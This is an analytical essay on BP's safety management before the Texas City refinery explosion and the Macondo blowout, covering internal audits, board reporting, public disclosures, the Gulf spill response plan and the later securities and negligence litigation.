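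BP's drilling practice required staff to enter a well-control incident in Tr@ction, the company's reporting system. OMS then required an investigation to look for causes in how the company managed its work, and to set corrective actions with deadlines. Nobody entered the March kick. BP's wells team leader for the rig later said he had not known of the requirement, and that reporting such incidents was not normal in BP's deepwater Gulf operations.

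This was a compliance gap, because BP already treated the drilling practice as binding at Macondo and its staff had applied for exceptions to it. But the slow roll-out helps explain the gap, since the well site leaders were not due to be trained in the practice until five weeks after the kick.

Both companies examined the March kick. BP's specialists studied the geology and the methods for predicting pressure, and circulated lessons by email, including one about communication between the rig and the Houston office. Transocean, whose procedures required a root-cause analysis, attributed the kick to drilling into abnormal pressure and listed no corrective actions in its report. These explanations covered why fluid had entered the well, but not why the crew had taken half an hour to notice. After the blowout, BP's wells team leader called the crew's response in March "very poor". On 20 April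 the well flowed for almost an hour before the crew noticed.

The CSB treated the March kick as a missed opportunity, and it probably was, since the companies had six weeks to improve the crew's monitoring. But an entry in Tr@ction would not have guaranteed a better investigation. Transocean's rules already required it to look for a root cause, and the company met them with a form that identified nothing for the crew to change.

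### Transocean's system and BP's timetable

BP has a fair answer to part of this criticism. It had agreed to leave the drilling crew under Transocean's system rather than forgotten to impose its own. The contract between the two companies, first signed in 1998, provided for Transocean's system to govern the rig, and OMS accepted that arrangement. The strength of this answer depends on how well Transocean's system dealt with blowouts.

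Transocean's *Major Accident Hazard Risk Assessment* (2004) was specific to the Deepwater Horizon. A team carried it out over five days in August 2003 to demonstrate that the rig's risks were tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The team judged the consequences of a blowout "extremely severe" but the likelihood low, because none had occurred on that rig. The scale they used allowed a blowout to be rated medium likelihood only if the rig had already had one.

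The overall rating was medium, and the team recommended nothing further. Transocean's manual required the company to review and update the assessment, but nobody had revised it since 2004. After the accident, Transocean's technical staff judged this kind of assessment less effective than those other countries required.

Transocean was also slow to pass on a relevant warning. In December 2009, gas entered a well under one of its North Sea rigs after the crew relied on a barrier that had passed a pressure test. The crew shut the well before it blew out. On 14 April 2010, Transocean sent an advisory explaining that tested barriers can fail, but only to its North Sea staff. The National Oil Spill Commission's Chief Counsel found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it or a shorter version that the company had posted online. Transocean replied that the incident was irrelevant because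 it involved a different kind of barrier and a later stage of work on a well. The Chief Counsel's team was right to reject this argument, since both crews stopped expecting a kick because a barrier had passed a test.

Neither company had therefore taken full responsibility for the hazard. BP ranked blowouts among its worst risks in the Gulf but directed its plans at its own rigs. Transocean, which ran the hired rig, rated the same hazard as medium. The primacy of Transocean's system does not explain BP's failings in its own risk register, staff training and incident reporting, because BP could have changed these without any contractor's permission.

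BP's other defence is that a company with refineries, platforms and rigs around the world can't introduce a new system everywhere at once. The dates set for June and September 2010 suggest that it intended OMS to reach the hired rigs, and more of its new rules might have applied if it had drilled Macondo a year later. But BP chose the order of the roll-out, and once it had ranked loss of well control so highly, it had reason to bring hired rigs forward or to take temporary precautions on wells the roll-out had not yet reached. The delay also began earlier than the roll-out dates suggest, since managers had received the proposal to work through blowout barriers with contractors in May 2008.

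### Whether OMS would have prevented the blowout

The official investigations outside BP agree that management failed. The National Commission blamed "a single overarching failure - a failure of management" in an advance chapter of its report, quoted in *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011). *Catastrophic Failures in Risk Management* (Leiss, 2011) reproduces the Commission's broader conclusion that mistakes by BP, Halliburton (the cementing contractor) and Transocean cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry.

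Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011) explains that the Commission's chapter on the blowout summarised Bartlit's investigation, so the Commission and its Chief Counsel should not count as two independent sources. The CSB's work is more independent, although it cites Bartlit's report. Bartlit's team started with the technical mistakes and traced each one back to management, while the CSB compared corporate requirements with what happened at the well. Their agreement is good evidence that the management problems were real.

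BP gave a different emphasis in a statement carried by ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, attributing the accident to "multiple causes, involving multiple companies". The Chief Counsel also criticised Transocean and Halliburton, so BP's statement is compatible with a failure of management, but it leaves BP's share of the responsibility unclear.

BP's internal *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* of September 2010, often called the Bly report after the executive Mark Bly, also doesn't settle what would have happened if OMS had reached Macondo in time. The Chief Counsel's team noted that it differed from their own report in scope, purpose and conclusions. The recommendations that the CSB quotes from it include new indicators for drilling, such as the number of exceptions to the drilling practice and the amount of overdue maintenance on blowout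 preventers. These indicators would have helped BP notice departures from its rules.

The other inquiries also do not show that OMS would have prevented the blowout. The Chief Counsel made the much broader claim that better management of people, risk and communication would "almost certainly" have prevented it. The CSB wrote only that parts of OMS could have improved how the companies handled the risk.

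The link is fairly close for the cement. BP admitted that its engineering standards had required a formal risk assessment of the cement barriers around the well's steel casing. It also accepted that an assessment might have led the team to run a cement evaluation log, a survey that checks the cement after pumping. Nobody on the team appears to have mentioned the standard. Even if the team had done the assessment, it might not have run a log, or the log might not have revealed the fault in time.

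BP's rules also required managers to approve the replacement of anyone with specific knowledge of a project. In April 2010 BP replaced an experienced well site leader who had to attend a training course. His substitute had never been a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon and did not know the well's history. BP did not use its approval process for the change. That process might have led managers to keep the experienced leader aboard or to brief his substitute properly, though it might also have been a formality.

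Some OMS principles were so general that it is unclear exactly what complying with them would have changed. One called for leaders who created "clear delegation and accountability". In early April 2010, BP reorganised its exploration group so that engineers and operations staff reported to different managers. This left only the vice president for Gulf drilling with authority over both at Macondo. A senior engineer on the team later told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for compliance with the company's drilling safety standards. Managers could have sincerely endorsed the principle and still carried out the reorganisation.

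The misread pressure test is the strongest reason to doubt that OMS would have been enough. To check the cement, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that oil or gas was leaking in. The readings showed a leak. BP's two well site leaders nevertheless accepted a Transocean crew member's explanation that a "bladder effect" had caused the pressure. According to every witness the Chief Counsel's team cites, this effect does not exist.

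The vice president for Gulf drilling and another senior BP engineer were aboard the rig that day, but the well site leaders did not ask either for a second opinion. When the vice president read the explanation in an email after the accident, he replied with several lines of question marks, so he would probably have challenged it on the day.

BP managers said after the accident that the well site leaders should have called shore, but they could not identify any policy that required it. Bly told the Commission that calling was an expectation, but added, "I don't know if it's the policy". BP apparently made the call compulsory after the accident. BP had also not formally trained the well site leaders to perform or interpret the test.

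## What internal audits and surveys had reported before each accident

BP's staff, auditors and consultants had recorded much of what the accident investigators later found. At Texas City these records go back to at least 2001, and some reached senior executives in London. The public saw none of them until after the explosion. The records from the Gulf of Mexico are less alarming, but they also described gaps that BP had not closed by April 2010.

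### Studies and audits at Texas City

Federal rules require a process safety audit every three years, and BP used auditors from its other sites. In 2001 they found that some of the refinery's operating procedures were out of date and did not match what operators did, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. They recommended a full check of the procedures at every unit, which might have exposed the faulty start-up procedure that managers were certifying each year. But the auditors had one week for the whole refinery, and none of their findings mentioned the unit that later exploded. When BP repeated the audit in March 2004, a fifth of the refinery's open process safety actions were overdue, and staff were still making changes before anyone had approved them.

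A study of the refinery's condition in 2002 was more urgent. The new director of BP's businesses around Houston thought the refinery was "in complete decline" and ordered the study after consulting London. The study team counted more than 80 releases of oil or gas in 2000 and 2001 and wrote of "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", though they rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent. They recommended $235 million in extra maintenance, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities, and a further study of what the process units needed. BP never did the further study, and the explosion later happened in one of those units.

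London executives saw the 2002 study, and BP's vice president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state. The answer, dated 28 October 2002, was that a decade of falling maintenance budgets had caused the problems. Maintenance spending had dropped 41 percent between 1992 and 1999. Eleven days earlier, the same vice president had told refinery heads that the refining business was in financial "crisis mode". After that message, the manager of the western half of Texas City, which included the unit that exploded, told supervisors to cut spending and approve no new training courses, though he added that safety should not suffer.

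| Date | Record | Who received it | What BP did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study of the refinery's condition | Site director, London executives | Started a repair programme in 2003, mostly for infrastructure |
| September 2003 | GHSER audit of the Houston-area sites | Site director | Put some repairs in the 2005 budget and began a programme on following rules |
| March 2004 | Internal Audit's review of 35 GHSER audits across BP | Chief executive of refining and marketing | Ordered reviews of vehicle safety and of how sites controlled hazardous work |
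| August and September 2004 | Process safety results | Refinery managers, BP's refining leaders | Added completion of process safety actions to the site's goals in early 2005 |
| November 2004 | "Safety Reality" presentation on 23 deaths since 1974 | All site supervisors | Told supervisors to enforce work rules |
| January 2005 | Telos survey of the workforce | Refinery leaders, then London refining executives | Refinery leaders accepted the findings and asked for $41 million more in 2006 |

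BP responded to most of these warnings, but its responses often dealt with a different problem. In 2003 the GHSER auditors told managers to stop tolerating overdue inspections and unaddressed major risks. The site director was disappointed by the audit because "many things have shown up before". The refinery responded with a programme that concentrated on whether workers followed safety rules.

The same thing happened across the company six months later. BP's internal auditors in London found weaknesses in leadership and accountability at 28 of 35 business units, and wrote that units did not understand or address their major hazards. The findings were about managers, but the chief executive of refining and marketing responded by telling managers to check that workers complied with BP's "Golden Rules", which mainly covered jobs such as lifting loads and working at heights.

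The refinery's own accident inquiries also blamed management. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining the pipe, but nobody did. During a maintenance shutdown, workers had found that the pipe was thinning but restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that staff felt pressure to meet the schedule and that "bad news is not encouraged". A year after the fire, supervisors put off repairing the level gauge on the tower that overflowed.

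### The Telos survey

In late 2004 the head of the refinery asked the Telos Group, a safety consultancy, for the "brutal facts" about the site's management and culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, 69 of them supervisors. They delivered their report in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

The Telos consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees described worn equipment, thin staffing and poor training, and many thought production and budgets came first. Some said investigators were too quick to blame the operator. The consultants also saw a high risk that staff would tick off a safety task and then forget about the hazard. The CSB later found that this had happened in the trailer review and the start-up checks. The CSB quotes Telos's conclusions but not its percentages, so its account does not show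 how many employees held each view.

Refinery leaders asked the consultants from Telos what made safety so hard to manage at Texas City. The consultants replied that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time, or such "intensity of worry" among those "closest to the valve". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". The consultants thought this was because an injury counted against a manager straight away, while the consequences of neglecting a pipe might fall on a successor. Senior contractors, who also worked at other plants in the area, pointed out hazards at Texas City that they said they would not find elsewhere.

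The head of the refinery accepted the findings and took responsibility for them. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he summarised them for the plant's supervisors. He also wrote in the summary that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

BP executives in London also knew about these problems. In February 2005, refinery managers gave BP's group vice president for refining and his North American counterpart a presentation on the Telos findings, the three deaths in 2004, the budget cuts and the unfinished safety actions. A refining vice president responsible for health and safety later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

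BP had reason to know that measures such as days away from work were not a good indication of process safety. Three of its process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had written this in a 2004 article on the accidents at Grangemouth.

### Budget and fatality warnings in early 2005

In late 2004, BP's refining leaders asked for a 25 percent cut in the 2005 budget, and the first proposals reduced even the capital for keeping the plant safe to run. The head of the refinery argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

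The refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email of 20 February 2005 that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". According to the CSB, the manager meant a catastrophe. The site's safety plan for the year, dated 15 March, included the risk that the refinery would "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". It also recorded that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

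The prediction of a death, one of the best-known details of the case, was less remarkable than it sounds because Texas City had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. If deaths had occurred independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next 18 months would have been about 68 percent. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since some accidents killed several people at once. The plan's prediction also covered any kind of death, including one from a fall. The email is better evidence that someone expected a major accident, though it did not specify a location. When the plan and the email were written, BP had too little time to do much repair work before 23 March, but it could still have moved trailers.

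### How warnings faded on the way to the board

Under GHSER, the head of each business unit was supposed to report on safety every year to the group chief executive, but the report went only to the staff of the vice president for refining. They combined it with reports from the other refineries, and the refining and marketing division then combined the result with reports from its other businesses. The Baker Panel found that by that stage the report no longer gave separate figures for each refinery. A further summary went to the board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.

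An average across refineries can hide a serious problem at one of them. If four refineries finish 95 percent of their safety actions on time and a fifth finishes 35 percent, the average is 83 percent, which looks like a mild problem at all five.

The division's report for 2004 claimed "real advancements" in safety performance and left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. The CSB wrote that none of these accidents appeared in the GHSER reports to group executives and the board. That statement seems too sweeping, because the Baker Panel quotes the committee's report for 2003, written after the year had ended, which named the early 2004 fire at the Texas City refinery as a sign of long-standing failings in process safety.

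The reports to the committee were fairly candid about general problems:

- The report for 2001 called the possible failure of process equipment "a high risk issue for the company".
- A year later, managers told the committee that business units had not fully adopted BP's safety standards.
- In the report for 2004, they admitted "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules.

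The directors therefore knew that BP had trouble getting its own rules followed. They had much less information about where the trouble was worst or whether it was growing. In the 2002 report, managers had said they would monitor overdue inspections and accidental releases, but no later report to the committee gave the results. At Texas City, releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The figures the committee received for 2003 showed improvement across BP. Major incidents related to equipment integrity had fallen from 63 to 37, and "high potential" incidents, which could have become major ones, had fallen from 477 to 402. The Baker Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly changes in their number to mean much, which is a fair criticism of the first figure. The second has a different weakness, because it depended on staff reporting their near misses, and Texas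 City reported one high potential incident of any kind in 2003.

Aggregation partly explains why the board's committee had so little detail, but it doesn't excuse the executives in charge of refining, who had the 2002 study, the 2004 results and the Telos findings, all specific to Texas City.

### BP's reviews in the Gulf of Mexico

In the internal records from before Macondo, people in the Gulf mostly wrote that parts of the safety system were missing or weak, whereas people at Texas City had written that the plant was dangerous. Three of the Gulf records concerned gaps that mattered on the Deepwater Horizon.

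The mildest warning was a May 2008 proposal to share responsibility for blowout barriers with contractors, which BP never implemented, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. A proposal is easier to set aside than an audit finding because nobody has to record a reason or a completion date. The drilling group's January 2010 criticism of its own risk registers and the February 2010 review of bridging documents were more pointed, because both found fault with documents BP was already using.

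BP had almost two years to act on the 2008 proposal but only about two months after the bridging review. It could have rewritten the Deepwater Horizon's five-page bridging document in those two months. Agreeing with each contractor on who had the final say on a pressure test would have taken longer, but BP could have started with high-risk rigs such as this one.

The findings of January and February 2010 are good evidence that BP knew its system had gaps. But they applied to much of BP's hired fleet in the Gulf, and the other rigs did not explode, so they are only weak evidence that BP should have expected a blowout at Macondo.

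### Warnings that came to nothing

The main difficulty with all such records is that a large company produces warnings constantly, and after a disaster investigators collect the ones that fit. The Baker Panel acknowledged that it was reading the reports to BP's board with "20/20 hindsight". A fair test would count all similar warnings at BP and its competitors, and how many of them came before a serious accident. Neither the Panel nor the CSB set out to do that, but the Panel's data on BP's other refineries give a partial answer.

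Poor audit results were common at BP's five US refineries. The Panel read 11 process safety audits from these refineries, and nine included a finding about the inspection, testing or upkeep of equipment. In 2002, auditors at the refinery in Carson, California, found 650 pressure relief valves and 62 pressure vessels past their inspection dates, but Carson had no disaster like the one at Texas City. Treating a long list of overdue inspections as the sign of a coming explosion would have meant raising the alarm at nearly every BP refinery in the country.

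The incident counts were no better as a guide. These are the totals that the refineries reported in the five years before the explosion:

| Refinery | High potential incidents, 2000–2004 | Major incident announcements, 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 5 | 4 |
| Cherry Point | 1 | 0 |
| Texas City | 3 | 10 |
| Toledo | 24 | 4 |
| Whiting | 5 | 18 |

The first column would have led an executive to worry about Toledo, and the second about Whiting. The Panel suspected that staff at Texas City and Whiting were failing to report near misses, because a refinery should have more near misses than major incidents. If so, Texas City's low number of near misses was itself a bad sign, but only a reader who already knew about the underreporting would have recognized it as one.

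People also stop worrying when small accidents end harmlessly. After a fire at the Toledo refinery, an employee wrote in an email that it was a "non-event type of fire" that had happened there many times. At Texas City, the blowdown system that released the fatal cloud had been involved in eight earlier incidents, and staff investigated only two of them as safety incidents. People who had seen the other six pass must have thought the system was fairly safe.

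Some of the warnings about Texas City set it apart from other refineries. In August 2004 its process safety manager showed that it accounted for more than 90 percent of the cost of process safety incidents in BP's refining business so far that year, and 45 percent over five years. Its size and complexity partly explained this, but size would not explain why it ranked 79th of 82 US refineries in an industry comparison of how much of the time equipment was fit to run. BP's refining leaders classed it as high-risk in September 2004. The Telos consultants and the contractors, who knew other plants, also thought it unusual. An executive choosing one refinery for urgent attention that autumn would have had good reason to choose Texas City.

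There is less evidence about other companies. In 2003 a consultant told BP's top executives that the company's American systems for complying with health, safety and environmental law were less developed than its competitors', though improving. The consultant's work built on an assessment that dealt mainly with environmental rules, so it provides little evidence about explosions.

The hindsight objection applies most strongly to the claim that BP should have foreseen the explosion, and much less to the claim that it could have known its rules were not being followed. An inspection is overdue whether or not the pipe later bursts, and the 2001 auditors could compare a written procedure with an operator's habits without predicting anything. Managers could also have acted on many of these findings at little cost, for instance by checking each unit's procedures as the auditors had asked.

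It is harder to judge how far a frightened workforce or a damning study should have led BP to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or shut units down. That depends on how often refineries with similar internal reports go on to have a year without a disaster, and companies that avoid disasters seldom have to disclose such reports.

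## What BP told shareholders and regulators, and how the courts tested it

The warnings in BP's audits and surveys stayed inside the company, so outsiders had to judge its safety from its annual and sustainability reports and the plans it filed with regulators. After the blowout, congressional staff and the courts checked some of these documents against the facts.

### Safety reporting after Texas City

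Before the Texas City explosion, BP's public safety data consisted mainly of injury counts. The company published figures up to 2004 on its website. *RIF (Group)* shows the recordable injury rate for employees and contractors, and other charts nearby cover deaths and days lost to injury. Investors could not have learned from these charts that releases at Texas City had risen by half in two years.

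In its sustainability report for 2005, BP described its investigation of the explosion, a "fundamental" review of its safety systems, and new spending on its plants. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board contrasted this account with the hundreds of violations that OSHA inspectors found at the same refinery in 2009. BP could have described its intentions honestly and then failed to carry them out, so the contrast does not prove that the 2005 report was false. But the report was mostly narrative, without the dates and numbers readers needed to follow BP's progress.

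Outsiders could check at least one of BP's responses to the explosion by comparing a public recommendation with the directors' published biographies. In 2007 the CSB recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with experience of refinery operations and process safety. By April 2010 no independent director had that background, and none on the board's safety committee had worked in offshore drilling. BP had instead hired an outside expert to advise the board for five years, created a senior committee on operational risk, and begun giving directors regular process safety indicators. These may have been reasonable substitutes, so the lack of a director with that background was only weak evidence of a wider problem.

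### The 2009 annual report

BP filed its annual report for 2009 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, on 5 March 2010, about six weeks before the blowout. The chairman wrote in his letter to shareholders that BP worked "at the frontiers of the energy industry". Tony Hayward, the chief executive, reported progress on safety in his own letter. The table lists the report's main safety figures alongside what a reader would still have needed to know.

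| What BP reported for 2009 | What a reader still needed |
|---|---|
| 47 of 54 exploration and production sites had moved to OMS | Whether OMS was in use for drilling on hired rigs |
| Injury rate of 0.34, down 20 percent in a year | Any measure of the risk of explosions or blowouts |
| Reported major incidents in refining and marketing down 90 percent since 2005 | The number of incidents in each year, BP's target, and figures for other companies |
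| 234 oil spills, down from 335 in 2008 | Near misses and the condition of safeguards |

BP described OMS in the report as "a common framework for all BP operations", and Hayward expected all of them to be using it by the end of 2010. A careful reader would therefore have known that the roll-out was unfinished, but would probably have worried about the seven exploration and production sites that had not yet moved to OMS. The Gulf of Mexico was probably not one of them, because BP already counted it as having moved, even though its drilling group was only starting to use the system.

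The 90 percent fall in major incidents is hard to interpret without the counts. A fall from 50 incidents to five and a fall from ten to one are both 90 percent, but the first leaves five times as many incidents. BP also measured the change from 2005, the year of the Texas City explosion. If that was an unusually bad year, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The CSB pointed out that BP evidently had the counts, so it could have published them with little effort.

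BP reported 340 oil spills in 2007, 335 in 2008 and 234 in 2009, though the CSB misprints the year of the last figure as 2007. BP's *Sustainability Review 2010* (2010) repeated these figures and added a broader measure, losses of primary containment, which are escapes of material from the pipe, tank or vessel meant to hold it. These losses fell 18 percent from 2008 to 2009, from 658 to 537, while oil spills fell 30 percent.

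A count of spills also gives a leaking drum the same weight as a blowout. BP reported 261 spills for 2010, only 27 more than the year before, although the count presumably included Macondo. BP excluded the Macondo oil from its reported spill volume because it considered the estimates too uncertain.

Eighteen contractors died in 2009, 16 of them in a helicopter crash in the North Sea. BP disclosed these deaths, but together they would have added less than 0.01 to the injury rate of 0.34.

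The CSB's main criticism was that BP gave shareholders no leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, the frequency of kicks, or how quickly crews responded to them. These would have been more useful than the figures BP chose, but an annual average for the whole company might still have hidden a problem on one rig. BP also filed the report three days before the Macondo kick of 8 March 2010, too early to include it. Investors would have needed figures for Gulf drilling, published several times a year, to learn anything about that well.

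Other companies disclosed no more than BP. According to the CSB, Transocean's letter to shareholders for 2009 reported its "best-ever" injury rate and four deaths, but no measure of process safety. A year later, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its safest year ever by its own statistics, despite the deaths on the Deepwater Horizon. The industry's own comparison was also of little use to investors. *Safety performance indicators*, a report covering 2009 from the oil producers' association OGP, compares companies on injuries and deaths and replaces their names with codes.

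### What the disclosure rules required

American securities law requires companies to disclose information that would matter to a reasonable investor, but at the time no rule required oil companies to disclose specific process safety data. The CSB concluded that BP and Transocean had met the disclosure requirements.

In 2003, the SEC issued guidance telling companies to discuss the performance indicators that managers used to run the business, including nonfinancial ones, if investors would consider them important. BP's board was already receiving process safety indicators, so investors could argue that BP should have published some of them. The CSB acknowledged that the guidance might cover such indicators but preferred an explicit rule, modeled on a 2010 law that required mining companies to report safety information to their shareholders.

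Disclosure improved after the blowout. *Sustainable Extraction?* (2012), a study by Coburn, Salmon and Grossman for the investor group Ceres, rated the filings that ten of the world's largest oil and gas companies made in early 2011. According to the CSB, it rated BP's disclosure "good" in four of five categories related to deepwater drilling and "fair" on spill response. No company provided "excellent" disclosure. Even the best filings gave too few numbers for investors to judge whether the policies and actions they described reduced the risk of accidents.

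The Ceres ratings measure what companies wrote, so a company could earn a good rating with a safety system that existed only on paper. The ratings can help identify companies that disclose very little, but they cannot show which of two companies with equally full reports maintains its blowout preventers better.

### The Gulf oil spill response plan

In 2009, BP filed a 582-page regional plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf, according to Good Morning America. The Press Herald reported that oil companies submitted such plans when they applied for permits to drill deepwater wells. The Interior Department had approved them, according to Wolfarth, writing for an advocacy website.

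On 15 June 2010, while oil was still flowing from Macondo, a House subcommittee questioned the heads of five oil companies. Its staff had compared BP's plan with those of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Members set out the results in opening statements, which appear in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010):

- BP and three other companies had included references to protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.
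- BP and two others had listed a telephone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005.
- One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans, and the subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, called them 90 percent identical.
- BP and ExxonMobil used the same sentence for a blowout that nobody could shut off, promising to "assemble a team of technical experts".
- BP claimed that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, and three of the other companies claimed between 150,000 and just over 200,000.

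The plan's mention of walruses was harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody at BP or the Interior Department had read the plan closely with the Gulf in mind, or that anyone who noticed the error had not corrected it. BP's claim about its capacity was more serious. One member of the subcommittee estimated the leak at around 40,000 barrels a day, less than a sixth of what BP had said it could handle, and BP could not contain it.

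The companies also relied on much of the same equipment. Their five plans named the same spill-response contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of chemical dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. Sharing equipment is sensible because large spills are rare, but an official who read the plans separately might have thought the Gulf had five times as much protection as it did.

The Democrats who led the hearing wanted new legislation and had an interest in embarrassing the industry, but Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the full committee, agreed that a 500-page "cookie-cutter" plan was no answer. A 2010 press release from Ed Markey's office, *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses*, states that the companies admitted at the hearing that the plans were an embarrassment.

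BP gave Congress a more favourable account, saying it had begun sending skimmers, barges, aircraft and floating barriers immediately after the explosion, "in accordance with our spill response plan". It later reported that the response involved 48,000 people and 6,500 vessels at its peak. BP therefore seems to have followed at least part of the plan, but the oil flowed for 87 days. This suggests that the plan's main fault was an effectiveness gap.

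The spill plan is the clearest case in the BP record of a problem that could be found just by reading a document. A reader needed no engineering knowledge to question the plan's mention of walruses, and the government had held the plan since 2009. It is less clear whether the public could have found the errors in time, since the committee obtained the plans by asking the companies for them in June 2010.

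This kind of reading worked because the plan contained statements that anyone could check independently. A reader can look up where walruses live, but would need BP's internal records to learn what it meant that a site had "completed the transition to OMS". Readers also couldn't tell from the spill plan's errors how BP would keep a well under control, and it was a loss of well control that killed 11 people.

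### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans of this kind "fantasy documents". They cover disasters that an organisation has little idea how to control, and they serve mainly to reassure other people. His examples include the oil industry's plans for spills in Alaska and official plans for surviving a nuclear war.

In Clarke's explanation, an organisation wants to do something dangerous and needs the consent of regulators or the public, who ask how it would cope with the worst case. It has no experience of such an event, so its planners treat the disaster as a larger version of something familiar. For example, a company that has cleaned up small spills near the coast may plan for a huge one by listing more boats. The plan's exact quantities, telephone numbers and official approval then make the danger look manageable. Clarke did not assume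 that the planners were lying, since they might believe in the plan too.

BP's claim that it could handle 250,000 barrels a day fits this description well. So does the shared author, because a company that needed a plan mainly to get a permit had little reason to pay for an original one.

After a disaster, any plan that failed can look like a fantasy, so the label is easy to misuse. Even a poor plan may help by settling in advance who hires the boats. A fairer test is to ask, before anything goes wrong, whether the organisation has ever done what it promises, in a real emergency or a realistic exercise. In 2009, a regulator could have asked BP when anyone had last recovered oil from the open sea at anything close to the promised rate.

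### The shareholders' suit

Investors sued BP on 21 May 2010, a month after the blowout, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Public pension funds from New York and Ohio led the case, *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, before Judge Keith Ellison in Houston. They had to show that BP had knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and that this had cost them money.

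Ellison first decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so letting a claim continue means only that the statement could have been misleading. The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012) describes an opinion in which he dismissed some claims but kept many from people who had bought BP's American shares in New York. Claims by buyers of ordinary BP shares failed. Stempel's *BP Wins Dismissal of Part of Investor Lawsuit Over Gulf Oil Spill* (2012) reported that Hayward and Douglas Suttles, formerly BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production, remained defendants alongside the company.

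Two groups of statements about process safety became central to the case, one about the Baker Panel and the other about OMS. The Race to the Bottom, a legal blog, reported that Ellison found the investors' allegations specific enough where they concerned BP's claims about carrying out particular recommendations of the panel. Investors also alleged that BP had presented OMS as a system for all its operations without disclosing that it did not cover rigs owned by contractors. After the investors amended their complaint, Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, again dismissed some claims and kept others, including claims about the OMS statements.

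General assurances about safety, which lawyers call puffery, were too vague to sue on. Nobody can disprove a chief executive's statement that safety is the company's first priority, and courts assume that sensible investors pay little attention to it. But investors could check specific claims, such as that BP had carried out a particular recommendation or applied OMS to a hired rig, at least after they obtained its internal documents.

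This distinction is reasonable, but it makes publishing only slogans less legally risky than explaining which sites a safety system covers. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the details that outsiders most need.

The claims about BP's statements before the explosion failed as a class action because of a problem with damages. In December 2013 Ellison refused to let the investors sue as a class. Their method of calculating losses assumed that BP's statements had inflated the share price by the same amount throughout the period, so it would have produced the same damages whichever statements a jury found false. The investors then split into two groups, one for statements before the explosion and one for statements after it.

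The first group wanted compensation for the fall in the share price after the blowout, arguing that BP had hidden a risk that then came true. To see the difficulty with this claim, suppose investors paid $60 a share and thought a disaster that would halve the price had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, when the chance was really 2 percent. The hidden risk added an expected loss of about 30 cents a share over a year, but anyone who held the shares through the disaster lost $30.

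An investor who would have refused to buy at the higher risk could reasonably claim the $30, but one who would have bought anyway at a slightly lower price had overpaid by only 30 cents. The court would have had to ask each investor what they would have done, which defeats the purpose of a class action. Ellison rejected the pre-explosion class in May 2014, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

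He did allow a class action over BP's post-explosion statements about the size of the leak. BP settled those claims for $175 million, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment to about 13 February 2017. Some institutions had sued separately, and Ellison (2014), in *South Yorkshire Pensions Authority v. BP p.l.c. et al*, dismissed part of one set of their claims and let the rest continue. The class action ended without a decision on whether BP's statements about OMS had been false.

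### The oil-spill trial

Judge Carl Barbier heard the main trial over the spill, part of a group of cases known as MDL 2179, in New Orleans. On 4 September 2014 he found that BP had been grossly negligent, which in law means an extreme departure from the care the situation required. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. The finding of gross negligence raised the maximum federal penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled.

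Barbier relied mainly on the misread pressure test. That evening one of BP's well site leaders discussed the readings by telephone with a BP engineer in Houston. The readings did not fit a successful test, but neither man stopped the work. Barbier also held that other decisions, taken together, amounted to gross negligence. They included drilling the last part of the well with too small a safety margin and not surveying the cement.

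Neither ground depended on BP's failure to apply OMS to the rig. Barbier could decide whether BP's staff had acted recklessly at the well without deciding why the company had trained and supervised them as it did. Evidence about BP's management was available, including a report, cited by the CSB, in which Patrick Hudson, an expert witness in the case, described a culture that "continued to encourage excessive risk taking in pursuit of commercial targets".

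In ruling on punitive damages, he similarly distinguished conduct at the well from the company's. He thought BP's conduct deserved such damages but held that precedent in his region ruled them out, because it allowed them only if the misconduct came from company policy or if senior officials with authority over policy had taken part in it or approved it. The 2014 findings are therefore strong evidence of reckless decisions at Macondo but little support for the claim that OMS would have prevented the blowout.

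### What litigation adds

Unlike readers of annual reports, courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and can question its staff under oath. Most of what is known about the coverage gap at Macondo came from such documents and testimony.

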